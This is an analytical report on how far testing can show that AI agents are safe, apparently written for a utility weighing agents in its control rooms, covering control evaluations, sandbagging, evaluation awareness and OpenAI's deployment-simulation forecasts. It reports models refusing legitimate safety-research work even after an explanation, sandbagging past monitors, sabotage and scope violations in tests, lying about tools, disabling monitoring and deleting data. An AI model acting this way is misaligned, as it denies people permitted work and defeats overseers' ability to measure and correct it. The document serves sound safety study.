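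For the 49 honest assignments, the rule gives an upper bound of about 6% on the false alarm rate. For 637 clean runs, the number of main tasks in BashArena, it gives about 0.5%. At 10,000 runs a day, a failure rate of 0.5% would mean about 50 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, but the tests alone can't show that.

To show a failure rate below one in a million, testers need about three million clean runs on new tasks that vary as much as the real work does. Repeating BashArena's 637 tasks about 4,700 times each would produce enough runs, but they would mostly show how the agent behaves on those tasks.

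A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. In BashArena, each model accidentally opened the firewall once in 637 honest runs, an observed rate of 0.16% with an upper bound of about 0.7%. The other three harms never happened by accident, so their upper bound is about 0.5%. Redwood suggests that accidents should happen no more than once in a thousand times the length of the deployment, which for a deployment of 10,000 runs means once in ten million runs. The tests include far too few runs to show such a rate, so any claim to meet it has to rest mostly on reasons why honest work would rarely cause these harms. For example, an honest administrator has little reason to download malware.

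### Failure rates in industrial safety

Engineers who design protective equipment already work with very low failure rates. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a pump when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a range for the probability that the system fails on a "demand", which is an occasion when it has to act.

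Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from an annex to the standard, which gives the number of demands that existing software should have handled without failure to qualify for each level. For 95% confidence, the figures are:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 |
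| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three to the stricter end of each range. The annex is informative, not binding, and the standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the software.

If we treat an attack as a demand on the monitor, an undetected sabotage rate of 26% is too high even for level 1, which allows at most 10%. LinuxArena's rate is higher still, at 42%. The comparison is rough, because the standard deals with equipment failures, not an opponent looking for a weakness, and the monitors were weak. But a vendor would need much better scores than these to present an AI monitor as a protective system. According to the table, even level 1 would take 300 attacks in a row with no misses.

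The standard has separate limits for systems that operate continuously, which may be a better comparison for an agent that works all day. For these systems, Level 1 allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 100,000 hours. The table requires three million hours of operation without failure for Level 1, or about 340 years. A company could run 1,000 copies of the agent in parallel and finish in about four months, if it could find enough realistic work for them. Level 4 would take a thousand times as long.

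### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft systems that must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It uses the false-alarm formula above, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, for the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs. A system that just met the requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

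Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without a failure. Any greater confidence requires evidence from outside the test.

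Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible sources of such evidence, two of which resemble arguments that an AI vendor might make. One is the vendor's track record. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier uses, and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a vendor whose five earlier agents all succeeded, that chance is 6/7, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance that the next agent falls short.

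The other argument is for adding a second, different safeguard. If two monitors each missed 26% of attacks independently, both would miss only about 7%. But Littlewood and Strigini found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Similarly, an attack that gets past one monitor is probably harder than average for another to catch. A second monitor may still be worth having, but the company should measure how often both miss the same attacks instead of multiplying their miss rates.

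Testers also cannot reach very high reliability quickly by fixing each fault as they find it. The most frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them brings less improvement. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Daniels and Tudor point out that testers must restart the count of clean runs after any change, unless they can justify keeping the earlier results. For an AI agent, such changes would include a new model version or new instructions for the monitor.

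Computers have become much faster since 1993, so testers can now simulate far more operation. In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept this but consider their basic message still valid. They argue that once extensive testing is practical, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are completely trustworthy. Control evaluations have the same problem, because even three million clean runs give no assurance about a kind of harm the scorer can't recognise.

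They also argue that no single numerical limit applies to all software. How much testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. A small program that makes one decision is far easier to test than an agent that can run almost any command.

### The dispute over statistical testing

Daniels and Tudor go further, arguing that these statistical methods are unsuitable for most software. The methods assume that the chance of failure is the same each time the program runs, but a program may carry information over from earlier runs or depend on changing conditions around it. In one of their examples, a program that can't handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs without failure for about four years, and then fails on the next leap day.

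Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that this is a misuse of statistics and no reason to abandon them. Testers have to define what counts as one trial, make sure that earlier trials don't affect later ones, and test under the conditions the program will operate in. If the date affects the program, a test that covers only past dates can't support a conclusion about future ones. ControlArena's settings use a fresh sandbox for each run, which helps keep runs independent but doesn't make the tasks resemble a particular company's work.

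*A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) also defends statistical testing where the requirement is modest. Its example is the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence through statistical testing, which by the rule of three takes about 3,000 clean demands. The requirement could be this modest because the reactor had other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system that did not depend on the software.

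Both sides agree that pre-service testing can't show the extremely low failure rates required of some aircraft systems. For more modest targets, Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument, since Sizewell B shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions are much harder to defend for an AI agent that might be working against its operator.

### An agent that chooses its moment

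The rule of three works when the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in use. Suppose situations of type *s* make up a share *w*ₛ of real use, and the agent causes harm in them with probability *a*ₛ. Its failure rate in use is the sum of *w*ₛ*a*ₛ over all types. If type *s* makes up a different share *v*ₛ of the tests, the tests measure the sum of *v*ₛ*a*ₛ instead.

For ordinary mistakes, the two sums may be close if the testers have chosen realistic tasks. But a scheming agent could choose to cause harm only in situations missing from the tests, such as a real emergency at a water company when nobody is free to check its work. The tests would then measure a failure rate of zero, however many runs they included. Three million clean runs would still be good evidence that accidents are rare in situations like the tested ones, but they would not be evidence that deliberate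 harm is rare elsewhere.

The two sides of the software dispute nearly agree on this point. Daniels and Tudor note that a malicious person can hide a function that stays inactive until certain conditions occur, and that the software may work normally for years before then. Ladkin replies that the usual models can include such triggers if they occur at random, but concedes that non-random triggers make modelling difficult. An agent that waits for a good opportunity creates this difficulty.

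Failures may also happen at the same time. A thousand copies of one agent share the same model, so if one finds a reason to cause harm, the others may find it on the same day. An average of one failure in a million runs would then be a poor guide to how many failures could happen on the worst day.

Control evaluations avoid part of this problem because the testers order the agent to attack. But the score is usually an average over many tasks, and a real attacker could wait for the task where it is most likely to succeed. If an attack would always succeed undetected in 10 of BashArena's 637 tasks and never in the others, the average undetected sabotage rate would be 1.6%, but an agent that waited for one of those 10 tasks would succeed every time.

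Testers can look for such weak spots by reporting results separately for each task and each harm. Kaufman and colleagues do this for BashArena's four harms and find different levels of safety. But each result then rests on fewer attacks. If testers divided 1,000 attacks evenly among LinuxArena's 92 side tasks, each would get about 11. Even if the monitor caught all 11 attacks on one side task, its true miss rate for that task could be as high as 24%.

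## Does it matter if the model knows it is being tested?

The attacking model in a control evaluation normally knows that it is being tested, because the testers have told it to cause harm without getting caught, and real employers don't give instructions like that. There is a good argument that this doesn't undermine the result, since the testers want to find out whether the model can get past the safeguards, not whether it would choose to. Similarly, a bank that hires a locksmith to attack its vault can learn whether the vault is secure even though the locksmith knows it is an exercise.

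The argument depends on the attacking model doing its best during the test. A model that knew it was being tested and planned to attack after deployment would have a strong reason to fail on purpose, because that would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

### Attackers that hold back

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". In a control evaluation, it makes the safeguards look better than they are. Suppose a model could get past them undetected in a share *u* of its attacks, but fails on purpose in a share *h* of those. The testers will then measure

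measured undetected sabotage rate = (1 − *h*) × *u*

A model that could succeed 40% of the time but holds back in half of those cases scores 20%. The testers can't calculate the 40% from that score because they don't know how often the model held back. A scheming model could also choose which attacks to spoil. If it used its weaker ideas in the test and saved its best ones, the testers would fix the weaknesses they saw and miss those that its best attacks would exploit.

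According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could underperform on request without alerting monitors that OpenAI had built to detect underperformance. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being asked, but it does mean that testers who use a model of this class as their attacker can't rely on a monitor to detect whether it is trying.

*Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that fake good behaviour, points out that testers can only recognise underperformance relative to what a model can really do, which they may not know. In LinuxArena, for example, Claude Opus 4.6's attacks succeeded far less often than human-written ones. The model may simply have been a worse attacker, and there is no particular reason to suspect anything else, but its score would look the same if it had underperformed on purpose. Human-written attacks are therefore a valuable check,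 because they don't depend on the model's cooperation.

Testers can also try to bring out hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes research on "password-locked" models, which researchers train to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. Other researchers then test whether more training or different prompts can recover the skill. Detectors that read a model's internal activity look less dependable so far, because their performance varies from model to model and a detector for one kind of deception often does poorly on another.

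Refusals cause the same distortion but are much easier to see. Say the testers order 100 attacks, the model refuses 30, and 28 of the other 70 succeed undetected. The undetected sabotage rate is 28% if the testers count refusals as failed attacks, and 40% if they exclude them. The water company should ask for the second figure, since an agent that was trying to attack would not refuse.

Awareness could also affect the honest runs. If a model notices a test and works more carefully than usual, its monitor will raise fewer false alarms than in ordinary use. Once the model was deployed, the company would have more alarms to review than the vendor predicted.

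### Why awareness matters more in propensity tests

A propensity test is only useful if the model behaves as it would in real use. The results are misleading if the model notices the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" both for a model's ability to tell a test from real use and for its tendency to say that it is in a test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish two suspicions that bias test results in opposite directions. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, because it expects no consequences, and the test then overestimates the danger. If the model instead believes somebody is checking its alignment, it may behave unusually well, so the test underestimates the danger.

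Researchers have seen the second effect in several experiments. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four models harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. All four refused more often in every language when told they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which inserting or removing thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly.

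The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. The kind of test a model suspects may explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that suspect a test of their skills from models that suspect a test of their safety. An overall awareness rate mixes the two, so it can change while the part that matters for safety stays the same.

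Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI encountered both biases when they tested eight recent models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its authorised scope most often. It mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models misbehaved far less but recognised the test far more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

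In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left Astra out of a separate part of their study because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated the July 2026 incident in which agents in an AISI evaluation acted against real people whom Mythos 5 had wrongly described as simulated. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated. This advice would be hard to reject for a water company, where an agent could mistake a working pump for a simulated one.

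### UK AISI's attempt to make a test look real

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. A typical task was to help make another model less inclined to preserve itself, which the assistant could sabotage by doing the work badly.

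The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the work involved, and whether the assistant could talk to a user or worked alone. In some scenarios, the research would change the assistant itself.

The AISI team built the scenarios with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a second model plays the user and makes up the output of every tool. By default, the second model tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the team studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends in normal use and built a close imitation of it. The second model could also go back and try another approach when the assistant refused or mentioned a test.

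To find out how realistic the simulation was, the team collected real sessions in which AISI staff had used Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran them through the simulation. They then showed the models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did best, with 62% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the models did worse than guessing. GPT-5 did not take part in this comparison.

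The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from the real sessions, even though the scenarios ran in the same simulation. In explaining their answers, the models often mentioned how sensitive the work was and how much was at stake.

The team also counted how often a model brought up testing without a prompt:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
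| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures include passing remarks. A model would often mention that the situation might be a test, carry on with the task, and later reason as if everything were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its private reasoning, so its figure of zero can't be compared with the others.

There was no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, and people reviewed some of those. Every case they reviewed was a false alarm, usually because the model had given a sensible reason for a choice that was not the best.

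Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused a lot of the work. They objected to research that would reduce models' autonomy, for example, or said that they shouldn't take part in their own training. This happened outside the test as well. One researcher wanted help editing transcripts so that models in a test would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 refused even then. Refusing openly is much better than sabotage, but when a model refuses a task, the testers can't learn how it would have done it.

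Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research. They acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it was very confident it would not be caught, or in response to a trigger they did not test. They tested a limited set of scenarios and only one route to harm. They also expect more capable models to recognise such tests more easily.

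### How well models recognise tests

Most measurements of this ability use AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The model scores each transcript by how much it looks like a test, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always scores test transcripts higher than real ones gets 1.

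Needham and colleagues published the first benchmark dedicated to measuring whether models can tell they are being tested in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier benchmark tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

AISI's 62% is the share of pairs that a model judged correctly, so it is roughly equivalent to an AUROC of 0.62. The big difference is that AISI's real and simulated transcripts covered the same tasks, while a benchmark that compares exam questions with ordinary conversations gives the model many more clues. Much of the 0.83 therefore probably reflects what people in the transcripts asked for rather than how artificial the setting looked.

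*EvalDetectBench*, from September 2026, updates the earlier benchmark with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest release in each closed-model family outscored the older ones.

Li and colleagues also found that models respond differently to the wording of the question, and that the usual method of asking every model the same fixed set of questions can lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. They therefore chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

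The other flaw in AISI's earlier comparison is that the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions of its own. This may have affected the results, because when six models judged one another's real sessions, all six thought that those by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the least like tests. If Opus 4.5's writing style also made its simulated sessions look real, its 62% would understate how easily a model could spot the simulation itself.

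Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. But this assumes the model answers honestly. A model could hide its awareness by deliberately giving wrong answers, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for this.

One way around the problem is to look inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, August 2026) did this with six open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They built a simple classifier from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a test or real use. In every model, the classifier separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network.

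The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses per model to questions from an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal also predicted poorly which responses would mention a test. One limitation is that the classifier may have picked up some of the differences in topic, style and length between benchmark questions and conversations. Still, a low rate of mentions can't establish that a model is unaware. Anthropic likewise says that Mythos 5's awareness of tests is significant and "not always verbalized".

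Frequent mentions of being tested are more informative, and they have already made some tests hard to use. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that it expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model expressed awareness so often and Apollo had only three days for testing. Heidari and colleagues mention another case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment.

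### Artificial surroundings and unusual tasks

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model can recognize that it is being tested. One is an artificial environment, where, for example, a user behaves oddly or a tool returns implausible results. The other is a task so unusual or sensitive that a well-informed model would suspect a test even if everything else were realistic.

Better engineering reduces awareness of the first kind. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that the improved simulation mostly solved this part of the problem for the Claude models in the study. That may not last, since Astra's 89% came from a simulation built with AISI's own version of Petri. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

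Larger models also seem to use subtler clues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked small open models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. At around 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered. Companies generally use much larger models as agents, so tidying up a test's format will probably do less to fool them than it would small models.

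Awareness that comes from the task itself is harder to remove, but it may also distort the results less. Souly and colleagues argue that an agent given the same tasks in real use will be just as suspicious there, so the test still represents its behaviour fairly well. The argument fails when the test uses tasks that nobody yet gives to an agent, as tests of severe harm often do.

### A model in a simulated control room

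A control room could arouse both kinds of suspicion. Some evidence about the surroundings comes from robotics. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) had six models control a simulated robot arm in a laboratory and a kitchen. The instructions were harmless, but following them would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one task, the robot had to put down a knife, and the only free space was a child's toy box.

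In early versions, the models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately. Alt then added one or two routine jobs before the hazard. In the final version, the models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of episodes when they gave a single answer and 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. Their output rarely mentioned that the scene was simulated, even though the images were not photorealistic.

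This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a water plant, because it suggests that the simulation doesn't have to look perfect and that a stretch of ordinary work helps. But the figures mostly describe open models, because Alt could see only summaries of one closed model's reasoning and very little of the other two's. Models also tended to behave better when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the suspicion, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

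A model can check a simulated industrial plant for inconsistencies. For example, if a pump is running but the tank it feeds never fills, a capable agent may conclude that the readings are fake. Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises. Engineers can correct faults like these once they know about them.

They can do much less to make the task itself convincing. A request to reschedule pump maintenance would look ordinary in a test if the company already used agents for such work. An emergency in which the agent alone controls the valves, with nobody watching, would look strange to any model that knows how utilities operate. While utilities mostly keep language models on their business networks, the model would be right to suspect a test.

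If the company later gave an agent that authority, a real emergency might look as suspicious to the agent as the simulated one did. The test would then be more representative, but the agent might also mistake the real emergency for an exercise, especially since utilities run drills.

The company could tell which problem it has by repeating AISI's comparison with its own records. It would run the agent's everyday tasks in the simulated plant and ask the model to tell those transcripts from real ones. If the model did much better than chance, the company would need to make the simulation more realistic. If it did no better than chance on everyday tasks but still recognised the simulated emergencies as tests, more realistic pumps and sensors would probably not help. Good behaviour in those emergencies would then be weak evidence of what the agent would do in a real one.

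## How well do pre-release tests predict behaviour after release?

A developer can check whether a test predicts real behaviour by writing down how often it expects a new model to misbehave, releasing the model, and counting how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often ChatGPT would do things like lie to users about its tools. Their test measured the model's propensity to misbehave and included no hostile agent or side tasks, but like a control evaluation, it had to imitate real use.

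### Replaying real conversations

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. Another model grades the replies using a fixed set of instructions for each kind on the list, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks replies from the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two shares.

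They measure the error as a ratio:

error = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast)

If the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate is 30, the error is 1.5, where 1 is a perfect forecast. Because the same grader produces both numbers, a small error doesn't show that either one is right. If the grader missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast would still look accurate.

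Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or harmful effects on users, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. They used GPT-5 only as a starting point and forecast each kind of misbehaviour for the three later models, making 60 forecasts in total.

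The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before the release. It revised them after the release to include an improvement to the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### What the forecasts got right

Predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common helps developers decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's existing test uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared this test with deployment simulation on nine kinds of harmful content, looking at cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted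 the direction of 84% of changes that large.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the six that the challenging prompts got wrong concerned extremist content. No model had given an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still looks better in both comparisons, but its lead is smaller than in the headline figures.

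Most of the 60 forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5. These figures for GPT-5.4 show some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
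|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in the rate of lying about tools. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted that this rate would fall by more than 80%, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

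Forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

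The replayed conversations were also realistic enough that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all transcripts from traditional evaluations.

The only new kind of misbehaviour for the audit to find was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Applied retrospectively, the audit would have detected it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, but this assumes that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. One success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that assumption.

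### The guess that nothing would change

Before seeing the GPT-5.4 outcomes, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a very simple rival, which was to assume that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model. They scored both with a standard measure:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of real replies, and *K* is the number of those replies that the grader marked. A lower score means the forecast gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

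The simulation scored slightly worse on average than the simple guess. If neither method were better, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time. It was worse than the guess at predicting fabricated facts and better at predicting lying about tools, by about the same amount. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. With an accurate forecast for calculator hacking, the simulation would have scored slightly better than the guess.

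The researchers point out that the simulation did better on the kinds of misbehaviour that mattered most, those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer than the simple guess of no change for 8 of those 11 kinds, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and a guess of no change is bound to do badly on cases selected because the rate changed.

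The comparison with challenging prompts was more favourable to the simulation, which predicted the rate better for 6 of the 9 kinds of content. The average difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat this result as confirmed because they found and corrected errors in their data after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release were not clearly more accurate than those from the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.13).

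A water company that already uses an AI agent can apply the same standard to a vendor's forecasts of how the next version will behave. If the vendor's past forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each new version would behave like the previous one, the company has little reason to rely on the new forecasts.

### Where the errors came from

A replay of old conversations can mispredict a new model's behaviour because people use the new model differently or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the conversations matched, any difference from the real rates, apart from random variation, had to come from the environment. They then compared this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of the older conversations.

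The simulated environment caused the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because the simulation ran the model through different software than ChatGPT's users were served by. They have since fixed this.

Tools that depend on the outside world are a more lasting problem. A simulation can reproduce every word a user typed and still give the model a different situation, because a web search may return a different page than it did last month, and a file that the agent edited in the original conversation may no longer exist.

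Later results suggest that the environment still needs work. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared real GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.5's replays of the same traffic, and the median error was again 1.5. Some differences were small enough to be random variation, but several were not. OpenAI also could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

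The age of the conversations had a smaller effect. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single release than from one release to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

### Simulating tools for an agent

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which change something. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could do the damage testers are trying to predict, but if they disconnect the tools, the test no longer resembles the job.

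Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having another model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each task, with another copy of GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. A judge, also GPT-5.4, then compared the real and simulated versions side by side and tried to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the simulated version half the time.

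With no extra help for the model playing the tools, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave that model four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it could repeat the same response to the same command
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of responses that tools had given in other conversations
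- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time. This shows the output looked real to one judge, but a convincing simulation could still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. The researchers therefore also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real work.

A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, provides some further evidence. When OpenAI simulated Sol's internal use, it took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. Monitoring of Sol's actual use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size. Some of the replayed tasks came from a near-final version of Sol, which made this easier than forecasting the behaviour of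 an entirely new model. Even so, the result is encouraging for simulating agents that can change the systems they work on.

OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. The improvement remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. But Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did, so the lower total could mislead a company worried about credential theft. OpenAI describes the result as an additional signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety elsewhere, because customers use the model differently.

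These replays also cover only the last turn of each task, and a long-running agent may end up in situations that no earlier agent reached. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described unfamiliar failures during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had missed these failures. The company paused access and used them to build new tests before restoring limited access.

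### A control room has no past traffic

The main results cover a narrow part of AI use. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also excluded Codex, OpenAI's employees, and conversations with attached files. A water company would probably buy a business product or one built on the API, so the 92% and the 0.91 don't cover its kind of use. The tool experiment is closer to that use, but it covers software work by the staff of an AI company.

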